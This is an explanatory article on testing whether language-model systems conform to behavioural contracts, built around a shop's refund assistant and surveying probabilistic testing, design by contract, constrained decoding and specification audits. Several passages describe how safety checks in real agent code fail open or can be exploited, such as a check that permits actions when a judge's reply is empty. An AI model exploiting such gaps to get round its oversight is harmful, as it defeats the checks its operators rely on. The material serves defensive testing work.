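# Testing whether generative models conform to a behavioural specification

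## What it means to test a system whose output varies

Conformance testing means checking by experiment whether a system does what its specification requires. Engineers have long applied it to communication protocols and ordinary programs. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are harder to test because they can answer the same request differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

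### Where the variation comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

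Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer refund requests, and the model, about to state its decision in a reply, gives "escalate" a probability of 0.90, "refuse" 0.07 and "approve" 0.03. If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, about three replies in a hundred will approve the refund. The rest of such a reply will probably defend the approval, because each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A request therefore has a distribution of outputs, and each run draws one of them. Settings such as temperature sharpen or flatten the distribution, but turning them down does not always remove the variation.

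The effect is easy to see in agents, systems in which a model takes several steps and calls tools such as a search function. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

### A contract for a refund assistant

The shop's assistant reads a customer's message, looks up the order record and replies with a decision and an explanation. Before anyone can test it, the shop has to write down what counts as correct. A behavioural contract is a written statement of what a system must do, must not do and how often, under stated conditions. Each requirement in it that a tester can check separately is a clause. The refund assistant has four:

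- (A) The reply is valid JSON (a structured text format that other programs can read) with the decision approve, refuse or escalate.
- (B) The assistant never approves more than 100 euros by itself.
- (C) If the order record cannot be read, the assistant escalates.
- (D) The explanation agrees with the shop's policy at least 95% of the time.

These clauses have to be tested in different ways. A few lines of code can check clause A. Clause C applies only when the order record is unreadable, so the tester has to break the record on purpose. Checking clause D requires a person or system that can understand both the explanation and the policy. Clause D is also the only one that explicitly allows some failures.

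The system under test is the model together with its prompt, tools, settings, serving software and surrounding code. If the shop's code turns every approval above 100 euros into an escalation, the system satisfies clause B even when the model writes "approve, 140 euros". Someone who tested the model alone would report a violation that no customer could encounter.

A trial is one run of the system on one test input. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, judges whether the output of a trial satisfies a clause. The verdict is the tester's decision based on a whole set of trials. In ordinary software testing, the grader's judgement is usually also the verdict, because a single trial is enough.

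### From equality to probability

The usual assertion in a software test has the form f(x) = y: run the function f on the input x and check that the result equals y. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, replaces it with

P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ

The inequality means that the output on x satisfies the property φ with a probability of at least the threshold θ. For clause D, φ is "the explanation agrees with the policy" and θ is 0.95. The probability on the left is the pass rate, which a tester estimates as the share of trials that satisfy the clause.

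The first of the two changes is that the test checks whether a reply satisfies φ instead of whether it equals y, because many different replies can be equally good. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as often "distributional rather than point-valued". This change alone is not unusual, since a test of a sorting routine can check that the list comes out in order without storing the expected list.

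The threshold is the bigger concession, since any θ below 1 means that a system may sometimes break the rule and still count as correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, recommends this form even for safety rules, for example that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication should be below 0.01. Whoever writes the contract has to decide whether 0.01 is acceptable, because testing cannot settle that. Clauses A to C mention no rate. Read literally, they set θ to 1, which no finite number of successful trials can establish.

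The evidence also has to change. Bhardwaj asks for many runs instead of one, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide between pass and fail.

The formula concerns a single input x, while a shop cares about all the requests its customers send. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) treats these separately. It represents a model's generation as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each step between them. For each test input, it calculates the probability that the output satisfies φ. It then reports the fraction of inputs for which that probability is at least θ.

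The same overall pass rate can result from very different failure rates on individual requests. A pass rate of 95% over a thousand different requests could mean that every request goes wrong one time in twenty, or that 50 of the requests go wrong every time. In the second case, customers who send those 50 requests will get a wrong explanation however often they ask. Clause D as written does not distinguish between these cases.

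### What older testing theory contributes

Computer scientists worked out the main limits of testing well before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying every pair of factors would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

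*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the standard reply to the claim in its title: if the set of possible inputs is finite and small, a tester can try them all. Trying each input once is not enough when output varies, because one correct reply does not show that later replies to the same input will also be correct.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper "On Testing Non-testable Programs" concerns the grader, which software testers call an oracle. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if working out the right answer is impractically difficult. Clause D is close to non-testable in this sense.

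The vocabulary of specification, system, test and verdict is also old. In *Testing Concurrent Systems*, Tretmans (1999) describes conformance testing as experimenting on a black box and judging the observations against a specification. He calls a test suite sound if it passes every correct system, so that a failure proves a fault, and exhaustive if it fails every incorrect system. A suite with both properties would decide conformance exactly, but such suites are usually infinite, so testers settle for soundness.

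When a system's output varies, it can fail a test even though it conforms. Suppose an assistant's true pass rate on clause D is 96%, which conforms. If a tester runs twenty trials and requires at least nineteen successes, the assistant will fail about one time in five.

Model-based testing derives the tests from a formal model of the required behaviour. It needs a conformance relation, which defines when an implementation is correct with respect to a specification (Janssen and Tretmans, *Matching Implementations to Specifications*). In the well-known relation ioco (input-output conformance), an implementation conforms if, after any sequence of events that the specification covers, it produces only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output, so a system that stays silent when the specification requires an answer does not conform.

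*Ioco Theory for Probabilistic Automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) extends ioco to systems that make random choices. Under its relation, pioco, a system passes only if no forbidden output appears in the tests and the observed frequencies fit the specified probabilities. In the paper's example, a coin that is specified to be fair is tossed 100 times. At a 5% significance level, a split of 42 to 58 passes and a split of 38 to 62 fails.

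A music player used as an example in *Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2017) helps show why both conditions are necessary. The specification requires a shuffle button to choose between two songs with equal probability, but a faulty player chooses them with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Every song it plays is permitted, so a tester can find the fault only by counting how often each one is played. The paper distinguishes this kind of testing from the older practice of statistical testing, which picks inputs at random but does not check the system's own random choices. A test of the refund assistant will often involve both kinds of chance, since the tester samples requests and the assistant varies its replies.

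The two-part verdict carries over fairly well to the refund assistant, since clauses A to C list forbidden outputs and clause D concerns a frequency. The rest of pioco carries over less well. Its specifications attach probabilities to sequences of events. Nobody could write down those probabilities for free-text explanations, and the shop wouldn't want to. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time is broken, but an assistant whose explanations agree with policy 99% of the time is better than clause D requires. A behavioural contract can therefore bound the probability of a property and leave the rest of the distribution open.

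### Reproducible, consistent, conforming

People often confuse three questions about a system whose output varies: whether a result can be reproduced, whether the behaviour is consistent, and whether the behaviour conforms to the specification.

A result is reproducible if an engineer who reruns the recorded trial with the same input and settings gets the same output. This is mostly useful for debugging. As Huo and colleagues observe, a developer looking at a failure may be unable to tell a defect from an accident of sampling, and replaying the run would help. One way to make a run reproducible is to fix the seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. But an engineer who reruns one seed a thousand times and gets the same escalation each time has seen only one draw from the distribution of outputs.

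Consistency is how alike separate runs are when randomness is left in place. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If success means satisfying clause D, an assistant that does so in 95% of runs on every request conforms but scores 0.81, while one that violates the clause in every run scores 1. This is by design, since Rabanser and colleagues define consistency to be independent of capability and measure compliance with rules separately, but it means the score does not measure conformance.

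Consistency also depends on what one compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average score of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the arguments they passed to those tools (0.69). For the refund assistant, one such argument could be the amount to refund. Two runs that look up the order and then call the refund tool would match if one compared only the tools called, even if one run approved 90 euros and the other 120.

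Of the three, only conformance requires a contract. A team can measure the other two without deciding what the right behaviour is, which makes them easier to measure and tempting to use as substitutes. There is some basis for doing so. In Mehta's question-answering runs, the models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths, and 41 to 65% where they took four or more. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of the questions, but for most of the models some of it remained after correcting for difficulty.

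Testers should worry about the exceptions, where a model is consistently wrong. In those runs, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors fell on questions where it behaved consistently, though some of these were right answers that the automatic scoring missed. The pattern is starker in coding agents. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models attempt 50 software repairs five times each. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, yet on 19 of the 50 tasks none of its five patches passed the project's tests. The wrong patches for a given task also resembled one another far more than patches for different tasks did. That comparison is weak, because two attempts at the same bug will often edit the same lines anyway. Five runs is also a small sample, and an agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail all five more often than not. However, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that failure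 is usually less repetitive than success. On a customer-service benchmark, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 on one measure of agreement and pairs of failed runs scored 0.40. So agreement between runs is some evidence of correctness, but an agent that consistently misunderstands the task can produce it too.

A refund assistant could easily misinterpret its policy. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the assistant counts from the order date. It will reject the same valid returns of late-arriving parcels in every run, with the same confident explanation, and a test that checks only whether the answers agree will miss the error.

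Outputs that vary can also all conform. The assistant may word every explanation differently, and on a borderline claim it may refuse in some runs and escalate in others. If the policy permits either decision, all of those trials can conform. A shop could reasonably object to two customers with the same claim getting different answers, but it would need to add a fifth clause, because clauses A to D don't forbid this.

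## Writing a behavioural contract that can be tested

Clauses A to D are still too loose to grade with, because two testers could reach different verdicts on the same trials. Suppose the assistant approves 60 euros for a damaged lamp and, ten minutes later, another 60 euros for the same order. Clause B forbids approvals above 100 euros, but it is unclear whether that limit applies to each approval or to the total. Clause D is also ambiguous, since "95% of the time" could mean 95% of replies or 95% of whole conversations.

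### Preconditions, postconditions and assumptions

Programmers have a standard way to close such gaps, called design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed for ordinary software. Each component comes with preconditions, postconditions and invariants. A precondition must hold before the component runs, and the code that calls the component is responsible for meeting it. A postcondition must hold when the component finishes, and an invariant must stay true from one operation to the next. For example, a square-root routine might have the precondition that its input is not negative. If another part of the program passes it −4, the routine has not violated its contract, whatever it returns.

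For the refund assistant, clause A works as a postcondition. Clause B works better as an invariant requiring that the total the assistant has approved for an order never exceed 100 euros, which settles the case of the lamp.

Clause C is easier to get wrong. Its requirement has to include an unreadable order record as the event that triggers the duty to escalate. Because the assistant needs the record, a contract writer might instead list "the order record is readable" as a precondition. But a component has no obligations when its precondition fails, so the contract would then allow any behaviour in the one case clause C covers.

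Assume-guarantee contracts make this division explicit. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply them to agents. Each contract pairs an assumption A about the agent's environment with a guarantee G that the agent must provide. Both are sets of possible runs, and the agent satisfies the contract if every run it can produce lies in

G ∪ Ā

where Ā is the set of runs in which the assumption fails. In an example close to the shop's, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent keeps to it, the fault lies with the service.

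Under this formula, a run in a broken environment satisfies the contract whatever the agent does, so a badly configured test environment could produce a perfect score. Xiao and colleagues give such runs a separate value, "idle". Testers should exclude these runs from the pass rate and report how many there were.

Clause C also involves time. One way to write it is "always, if the record is unreadable, the assistant eventually escalates". A checker can declare this violated only when the conversation ends without an escalation, because until then one may still come. This wording is too weak, because an assistant that approves the refund and then escalates also satisfies it. The shop also needs to require that the assistant approve nothing once the lookup has failed.

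Xiao and colleagues compile such formulas into small automata that read an agent's recorded actions one by one and always give the same verdict for the same record. This works for anything code can extract from a tool call or text, such as an amount or a fixed phrase, but not for clause D.

### Adding a probability

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts design by contract to systems that sometimes fail. The contract has hard constraints, where a single violation is a breach, and soft constraints, which the agent may violate briefly if it recovers. At step t of a session, C_hard(t) is the share of hard constraints that hold, and C_soft(t) is the share of soft constraints that hold. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session that ends at step T if, given that the preconditions hold at the start, both of these are true:

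Pr[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p

Pr[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

The contract requires that at least a fraction p of sessions contain no hard violations. It also requires that, in at least a fraction p of sessions, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within k steps. With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, one may fail at any time without triggering the recovery requirement.

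Both probabilities apply to whole sessions, so they are more demanding than they look. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps. If the steps are independent, only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of sessions are free of violations. If the agent also repairs 95% of its violations in time, at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95% of sessions meet the soft condition. The agent makes just as many mistakes in both cases, but the 95% includes sessions in which it made some and corrected them. The two percentages therefore measure different things, though Bhardwaj presents the change as a jump from unreliable to deployable. Correcting a mistake afterwards may be good enough when the problem is a careless tone, but it is less helpful when the mistake was a payment.

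For the refund assistant, clauses A to C are most naturally read as hard and clause D as soft, but the definition doesn't fit them perfectly. It uses one p for both conditions, while the shop wants 1 for the hard clauses and 0.95 for clause D, so each condition needs its own p. With only one soft clause, C_soft(t) is either 0 or 1, so any δ below 1 has the same effect.

The recovery window k matters more. If k = 1, an assistant satisfies clause D even if it wrongly tells a customer the return is too late, as long as it corrects itself in its next reply. The customer may have given up by then, so the shop should set k = 0.

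The shop also has to choose how long a session is. If errors are independent, an assistant whose explanations are right 95% of the time gets every explanation right in only about 60% of ten-reply conversations. If the shop means that 95% of replies must be right, each reply is its own session, and the soft condition reduces to a pass rate of at least 0.95.

Definitions of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction vary, so anyone who meets the notation in a test report should check which one it uses. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj describes it as a satisfaction rate above p over k consecutive observations, with a measure of drift below δ. There k is a number of observations instead of a deadline for recovery. A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), returns to the original definition. It also warns against a stricter version that circulates under the same name, in which soft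 compliance may never fall more than δ short.

### Acceptable outcomes and missing evidence

For many refund requests more than one decision is defensible, and a contract has to allow for this. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, writes a contract as five parts, (C, I, A, V, G):

- C, the context, covers the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent must have.
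- I, the input domain, is the range of requests that the contract covers.
- A is a set of acceptable outcomes, any one of which satisfies the contract.
- V is the procedure that grades a run, using both checks in code and a model's judgement against a rubric.
- G, the operating envelope, limits time, cost, tokens and tool calls, and contains absolute security prohibitions.

If a customer sends a blurred photo of a scratched table, the set A might contain both "refuse and ask for a better photo" and "escalate".

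Song's grading procedure can return "indeterminate" when a grader reaches no conclusion about a run. For safety rules, this counts as a failure. For quality rules, the procedure excludes the run from the pass rate and counts it separately. The separate count matters because excluding runs can inflate the pass rate. If 90 of 100 explanations pass, 4 fail and 6 are indeterminate, the pass rate is 90/94, or 96%, and clause D appears to hold. If the six indeterminate explanations were all wrong, the true rate would be 90%.

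The example targets in Song's contract template use pass^k, the probability that k independent trials of the same task all succeed. This k is unrelated to Bhardwaj's recovery window. The targets are 100% for safety rules and at least 95% for quality rules. The quality target is much stricter than clause D, because for five trials to all succeed 95% of the time, each must succeed about 99% of the time.

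The most important rule in Song's method for the refund assistant is that missing evidence does not count as a verified negative. In one of Song's examples, an agent assumes a facility has no capacity because the database timed out. To prevent this, the system labels each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error or stale. Unless every required item is resolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing. The contract can allow an empty match to count as a real "no", but this should depend on how complete the source is. If new orders take an hour to reach the shop's database, an empty match does not prove that a customer never ordered.

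Clause C mentions only a record that "cannot be read", which covers a lookup error but not the other two cases. Song also separates escalating from clarifying, which means asking the caller to resolve an ambiguity. A mistyped order number should be clarified, but clause A allows only approve, refuse and escalate, so the shop would have to add a fourth decision or send mistyped numbers to its staff. Song supports the rule with reasoning and two worked cases, but no controlled experiment.

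With these choices made, the contract becomes:

| Clause | When it applies | What must hold | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every reply | The reply parses as JSON, and its decision is approve, refuse or escalate | Hard, p = 1 |
| B | Every approval | The total approved for the order, including this refund, is at most 100 euros | Hard, p = 1 |
| C | The order lookup returns an error, no match or an out-of-date record | The assistant escalates, names the missing record and approves nothing | Hard, p = 1 |
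| D | Every reply | The explanation agrees with the refund policy in force that day | Soft, p = 0.95 per reply, k = 0 |

Clause D also needs an assumption, that the shop has given the assistant the current policy.

### Clauses that code can enforce

Testing cannot establish p = 1, but the shop can do better for clauses A to C by making violations impossible, or nearly so. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction to the model, and nobody checks whether the model follows it. For a code-checked constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one. A capability-bound constraint holds because the component cannot break it.

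Clause B can be enforced at any of these levels. A sentence in the prompt will fail whenever the model makes a mistake or a customer's message leads it to ignore the rule. Code that adds up the approvals and escalates anything over 100 euros fails only if it has a bug. The shop could also give the assistant a payment account that cannot pay out more than 100 euros per order, so that the limit would hold even if the check were faulty.

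Clause C is easy to enforce because the shop's software can detect the failed lookup before the model writes anything and send the case straight to a member of staff. Nothing similar works for clause D. A second model could check each explanation before the customer sees it, but it would also make mistakes, so the shop would still have to measure how often wrong explanations get through.

Enforcing one clause in code can break another. If the code turns an approval of 140 euros into an escalation but leaves the explanation unchanged, the customer receives an escalation with a paragraph confirming the refund. This reply satisfies clause B but violates clause D. The tester therefore has to grade the reply that the customer would receive.

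Formal proof can strengthen enforcement. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a gatekeeper program checks a proof for each tool call that the agent proposes. A theorem then guarantees that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The theorem makes four assumptions, including that operations do not interleave and that they change the system as the designers modelled. If a payment service retries after a timeout and pays a customer twice, a model that counts one payment per call is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

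Limits in the operating envelope can be hard to enforce because, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out, stopping a model partway through a call requires support in the provider's interface.

### Constrained decoding for clause A

Clause A concerns the form of the reply, and software can enforce it while the model is generating. The technique, constrained decoding, is what usually lies behind the "structured output" options that model providers offer. It works as follows:

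1. The developer writes a schema, which here describes an object with two fields: a decision that is one of three words, and an explanation that is a string of text.
2. The software turns the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules about which characters may come next in each.
3. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
4. The software sets the probability to zero for every token that the automaton cannot accept in its current state. At the start of the reply, this rules out a token such as "Dear".
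5. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, draws a token and moves the automaton to its next state.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat. The end marker stays blocked until the object is complete.

Suppose the model has reached the decision field and gives "escalate" a probability of 0.60, "partial" 0.30, "refuse" 0.06 and "approve" 0.04. (For simplicity, each word is one token.) The schema does not allow "partial", so the software removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.70. The probability of "approve" rises from 0.04 to about 0.06. Without the constraint, three replies in ten would have failed clause A, and the shop's code would have detected the failures. The constraint turns those replies into ordinary decisions, and nothing in them shows that the model would otherwise have answered "partial".

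The guarantee covers only replies that finish. A reply that reaches its length limit before the closing brace is not valid JSON, so the surrounding code still needs to catch that case.

A reply can fit the schema and still be wrong. The assistant can approve a return 45 days after delivery and cite a policy that doesn't exist, all in valid JSON. Tightening the schema can make matters worse. Suppose the shop adds an amount field with a maximum of 100, and the model, which writes numbers digit by digit, is about to approve 140 euros. It writes 1 and then 4. The software blocks the 0 because 140 is over the maximum, so the amount will probably end up as 14 euros. That reply satisfies clauses A and B, but the customer gets a tenth of what the model was going to offer. Checking clause B after the reply is complete is safer, because the software can then escalate the case.

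### Contracts in open-source agents

Weng and colleagues examined how well real programs enforce what they need from a model, using 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. A call site is a place in the code where a program builds a request, sends it to a model and acts on the reply.

Reading the code shows which checks exist, but not which are missing. Weng and colleagues therefore reconstructed the contracts blind, using four AI agents that each received different material. The first read a call site and described what it had to achieve, but not how the current code did it. The second received only that description and derived the constraints the call site needed, including a constraint only if it could name a concrete failure that would occur without it. The third received only the code and listed the constraints it implemented.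 The fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers made 17,428 judgements to check the agents' work.

The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints in the comparison. Only 5.3% of call sites met their whole contract, even though 82% had checks in code both before and after the call. Many of those checks concerned form. STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to reply "Yes." or "No." The code tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so the program accepts the topic if the reply is a lowercase "no". An optional safety check in Gemini CLI uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a policy, and allows the action if the reply is empty, cannot be parsed or never arrives. Song's rule is meant to prevent this mistake of treating a missing answer as "no objection".

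The 63% includes 39 percentage points where the program did check the property but missed some values or paths. The 5.3% is low partly because all of a call site's constraints must hold at once. If a call site has four constraints and each independently has a 37% chance of holding, all four will hold about 2% of the time. Other analysts might also derive somewhat different constraints, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. A more avoidable failing is that the programs left 268 constraints on the form of a reply, such as limits on the length of a list, entirely to the prompt, although code could have checked them all.

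The researchers looked for gaps that an attacker or a model error could turn into a security problem. They excluded 83% of the gaps at the first screening, some because the only effect would be a failed run or a worse answer. A shop would care about some of those, because a worse answer could be a wrongly refused refund. Later steps left 60 exploitable mechanisms, of which 38 triggered at runtime, 36 of them with a real model. The team then wrote a small patch for each of these 38 to enforce the missing constraint in code. Every patch stopped the original exploit, but only 23 closed the mechanism completely. Like clause D, some of the other 15 needed a judgement about meaning that pattern-matching code cannot make.

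In 15 of the 22 cases where a mechanism never triggered, the model or a safety layer at the provider refused to produce the harmful value. A working check was seldom the reason, so a team that switches models may lose its protection without changing its own code.

### Prose specifications for whole models

The refund contract covers one task. Some developers also publish specifications for everything a model does, mostly in prose. The best-known is OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it has hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A "chain of command" ranks instructions by their source so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. Examples of compliant and non-compliant replies illustrate some of the difficult boundaries.

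OpenAI's test of a good rule is close to a definition of a testable clause. Given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. By this standard, "be honest" is a value but not yet a rule. OpenAI also publishes a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the assertions in its behavioural specification as it could.

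Some parts of the Model Spec cannot serve as contract clauses. It includes commitments about OpenAI's intentions, such as not optimising replies for revenue, which no sample of replies can confirm. It covers only the model, whereas the shop's contract covers the whole system. It also tends to describe behaviour up to three months before OpenAI's models show it, so some failures are expected, which would be unusual in a contract with a supplier.

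Principles in a long document can also conflict. In the shop's contract, a policy that promises immediate refunds for faulty goods would clash with clause B whenever the goods cost more than 100 euros. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such clashes on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave twelve models from four companies generated scenarios in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong divergence tended to indicate a problem in the specifications, such as contradictory or ambiguous principles. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice, the count does not show how often ordinary users run into these conflicts.

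On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update retires much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend. Both changes probably make testing harder, because formatting rules are easy to check, whereas a test whose right answer depends on what a user said last month has to include that conversation in its input.

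The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that in many of the examples, several principles already agree on the answer. Such examples are little help to a tester, who needs to know what the document requires when its principles conflict.

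Detailed rules let two graders reach the same verdict, and OpenAI argues that they reduce variation across similar prompts. It also argues that even a capable model needs them, because it cannot deduce which trade-offs between values people want. But OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. Rules can also become obsolete, as when OpenAI advised its models to show their work on problems that require calculation, which newer models do without being told.

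The shop faces the same choice on a smaller scale. "Refuse returns after 30 days" is easy to test, but it means turning away a customer who spent those 30 days in hospital. "Treat customers fairly" covers that customer, but two testers may disagree about what is fair. The shop can keep the 30-day rule and add "escalate" to the acceptable outcomes when a customer reports a serious illness. A tester can check the revised rule, but the shop will still have to anticipate other exceptions.

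## Deriving test inputs from the contract

Clause D requires 95% of explanations to agree with the policy, but does not specify which requests count towards the 95%. Suppose nine in ten of the shop's requests are routine and the rest are disputes, and the assistant explains 99% of routine decisions correctly but only 60% of disputed ones. Over the shop's real requests, its pass rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%, so it conforms. A tester who writes equal numbers of routine requests and disputes will measure about 79.5% and fail the same assistant.

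A pass rate is measured over some population of inputs, so the tester has to define that population, called the test distribution, before measuring anything. "All refund conversations that customers opened in the past three months, each counted once" is a usable definition, while "typical refund requests" is too vague. Each input includes everything the assistant receives, such as the order record and the earlier messages. If disputes make up a tenth of these conversations, the tester can still run extra disputes to learn more about them, as long as they are given a weight of one tenth when calculating the final pass rate.

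The choice of test scenarios can greatly change the result. Zhang and colleagues used three judge models to check five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, in scenarios that force a choice between two values. The judges found a problem with at least one of the five models in 23.9% of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from their pool, and in 82.1% of 1,000 scenarios on which the models had disagreed strongly.

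### What each source of inputs can support

Only a random sample of real requests directly estimates the pass rate that customers experience, and even that estimate describes past customers, who may differ from those returning presents in January. A random sample can also miss rare conditions. If one order lookup in 2,000 fails, a sample of 1,000 requests has only a 39% chance of containing any case for clause C. Long conversations are also hard to replay, because a customer's second message responds to what the shop's staff wrote at the time. Once the assistant answers differently, the rest of the recording no longer fits the conversation.

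Experts can write test cases for situations that real traffic rarely contains, such as a lookup that times out halfway through a conversation. The results can support a claim like "the assistant escalated in all 40 lookup failures we devised", but not an estimate of how often it escalates when lookups fail for real customers, because the experts didn't sample the cases from customer conversations.

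A model can quickly write thousands of test inputs, but their distribution depends on the model and its prompt. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used *Bloom*, an open-source tool for generating behavioural tests, to have different models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Generated inputs are good for comparing two systems on the same set, but anyone who reports a rate over them should also report which model wrote them and what instructions it was given.

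Adversarial search keeps changing the input until the system fails. One failure is enough to show that the system doesn't conform to a hard clause. For example, the assistant violates clause B if any message gets it to approve 140 euros. But the share of attempts that cause a failure mostly measures how good the search is, and a search that finds no failures shows only that this method found none within its budget.

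### SpecEval, an audit built from published specifications

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, generated tests from the specifications that AI developers publish. They proposed a minimum standard called three-way consistency: a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when the developer's own model is the judge. The audit worked as follows:

1. The researchers split each document into statements, such as "be rationally optimistic". OpenAI's Model Spec yielded 46, the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models 49, and Google's rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, 23.
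2. A model called the TestMaker proposed ten scenarios for a statement, for instance a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. It then wrote prompts for each scenario.
3. A Candidate model answered the prompts, and a Judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The TestMaker used the scores to choose its next scenarios, for three rounds in all. GPT-4.1 played all three roles at this stage.
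4. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, and checked a small random sample by hand.
5. Sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba answered the prompts under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.
6. Judge models read each answer alongside the statement and examples of good and bad behaviour, and decided whether it complied.

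On three-way consistency, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Generating everything cost about $60 and judging it about $25, so other groups could easily afford to repeat the audit.

The gaps between developers are hard to interpret because each developer's model was tested against a different document, and a vague or lenient document is easier to satisfy. Only OpenAI's came with detailed explanations and examples, so the researchers expanded the wording of the other two and added their own examples. Two judges' scores for the same model and specification could also differ by more than 0.09, while the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is under 0.06. However, averaging over three judges from different developers gave similar results.

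The paper's text describes choosing prompts spread evenly across the Judge's scores, but its pseudocode first keeps prompts where GPT-4.1's answers scored below 3, then fills any gaps with the lowest-scoring prompts left. Either way, prompts that GPT-4.1 handled badly are probably more common in the test than in ordinary use. Because the selection was based on GPT-4.1's answers, the test may also be harder for GPT-4.1 than for its competitors.

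To validate the model judges, Ahmed and colleagues had three people label 60 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The kappas for the three pairs of people were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Each person's average kappa with the judges was 0.25, 0.17 and 0.00. Most responses were compliant, which lowers kappa even when raters usually give the same label. The researchers conclude that the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but that standard was easy to meet because the kappas between people were so low.

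Some of the failures came from the specification. One OpenAI statement required the assistant to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When a prompt described an unconscious swimmer, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked these answers non-compliant. A developer who saw only the low score might conclude that its model ignores emergencies.

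SpecEval covers only single exchanges, and the models it tested are now old. OpenAI has since audited newer models itself in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation and its grading notes. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%, so compliance improved up to GPT-5 and then levelled off.

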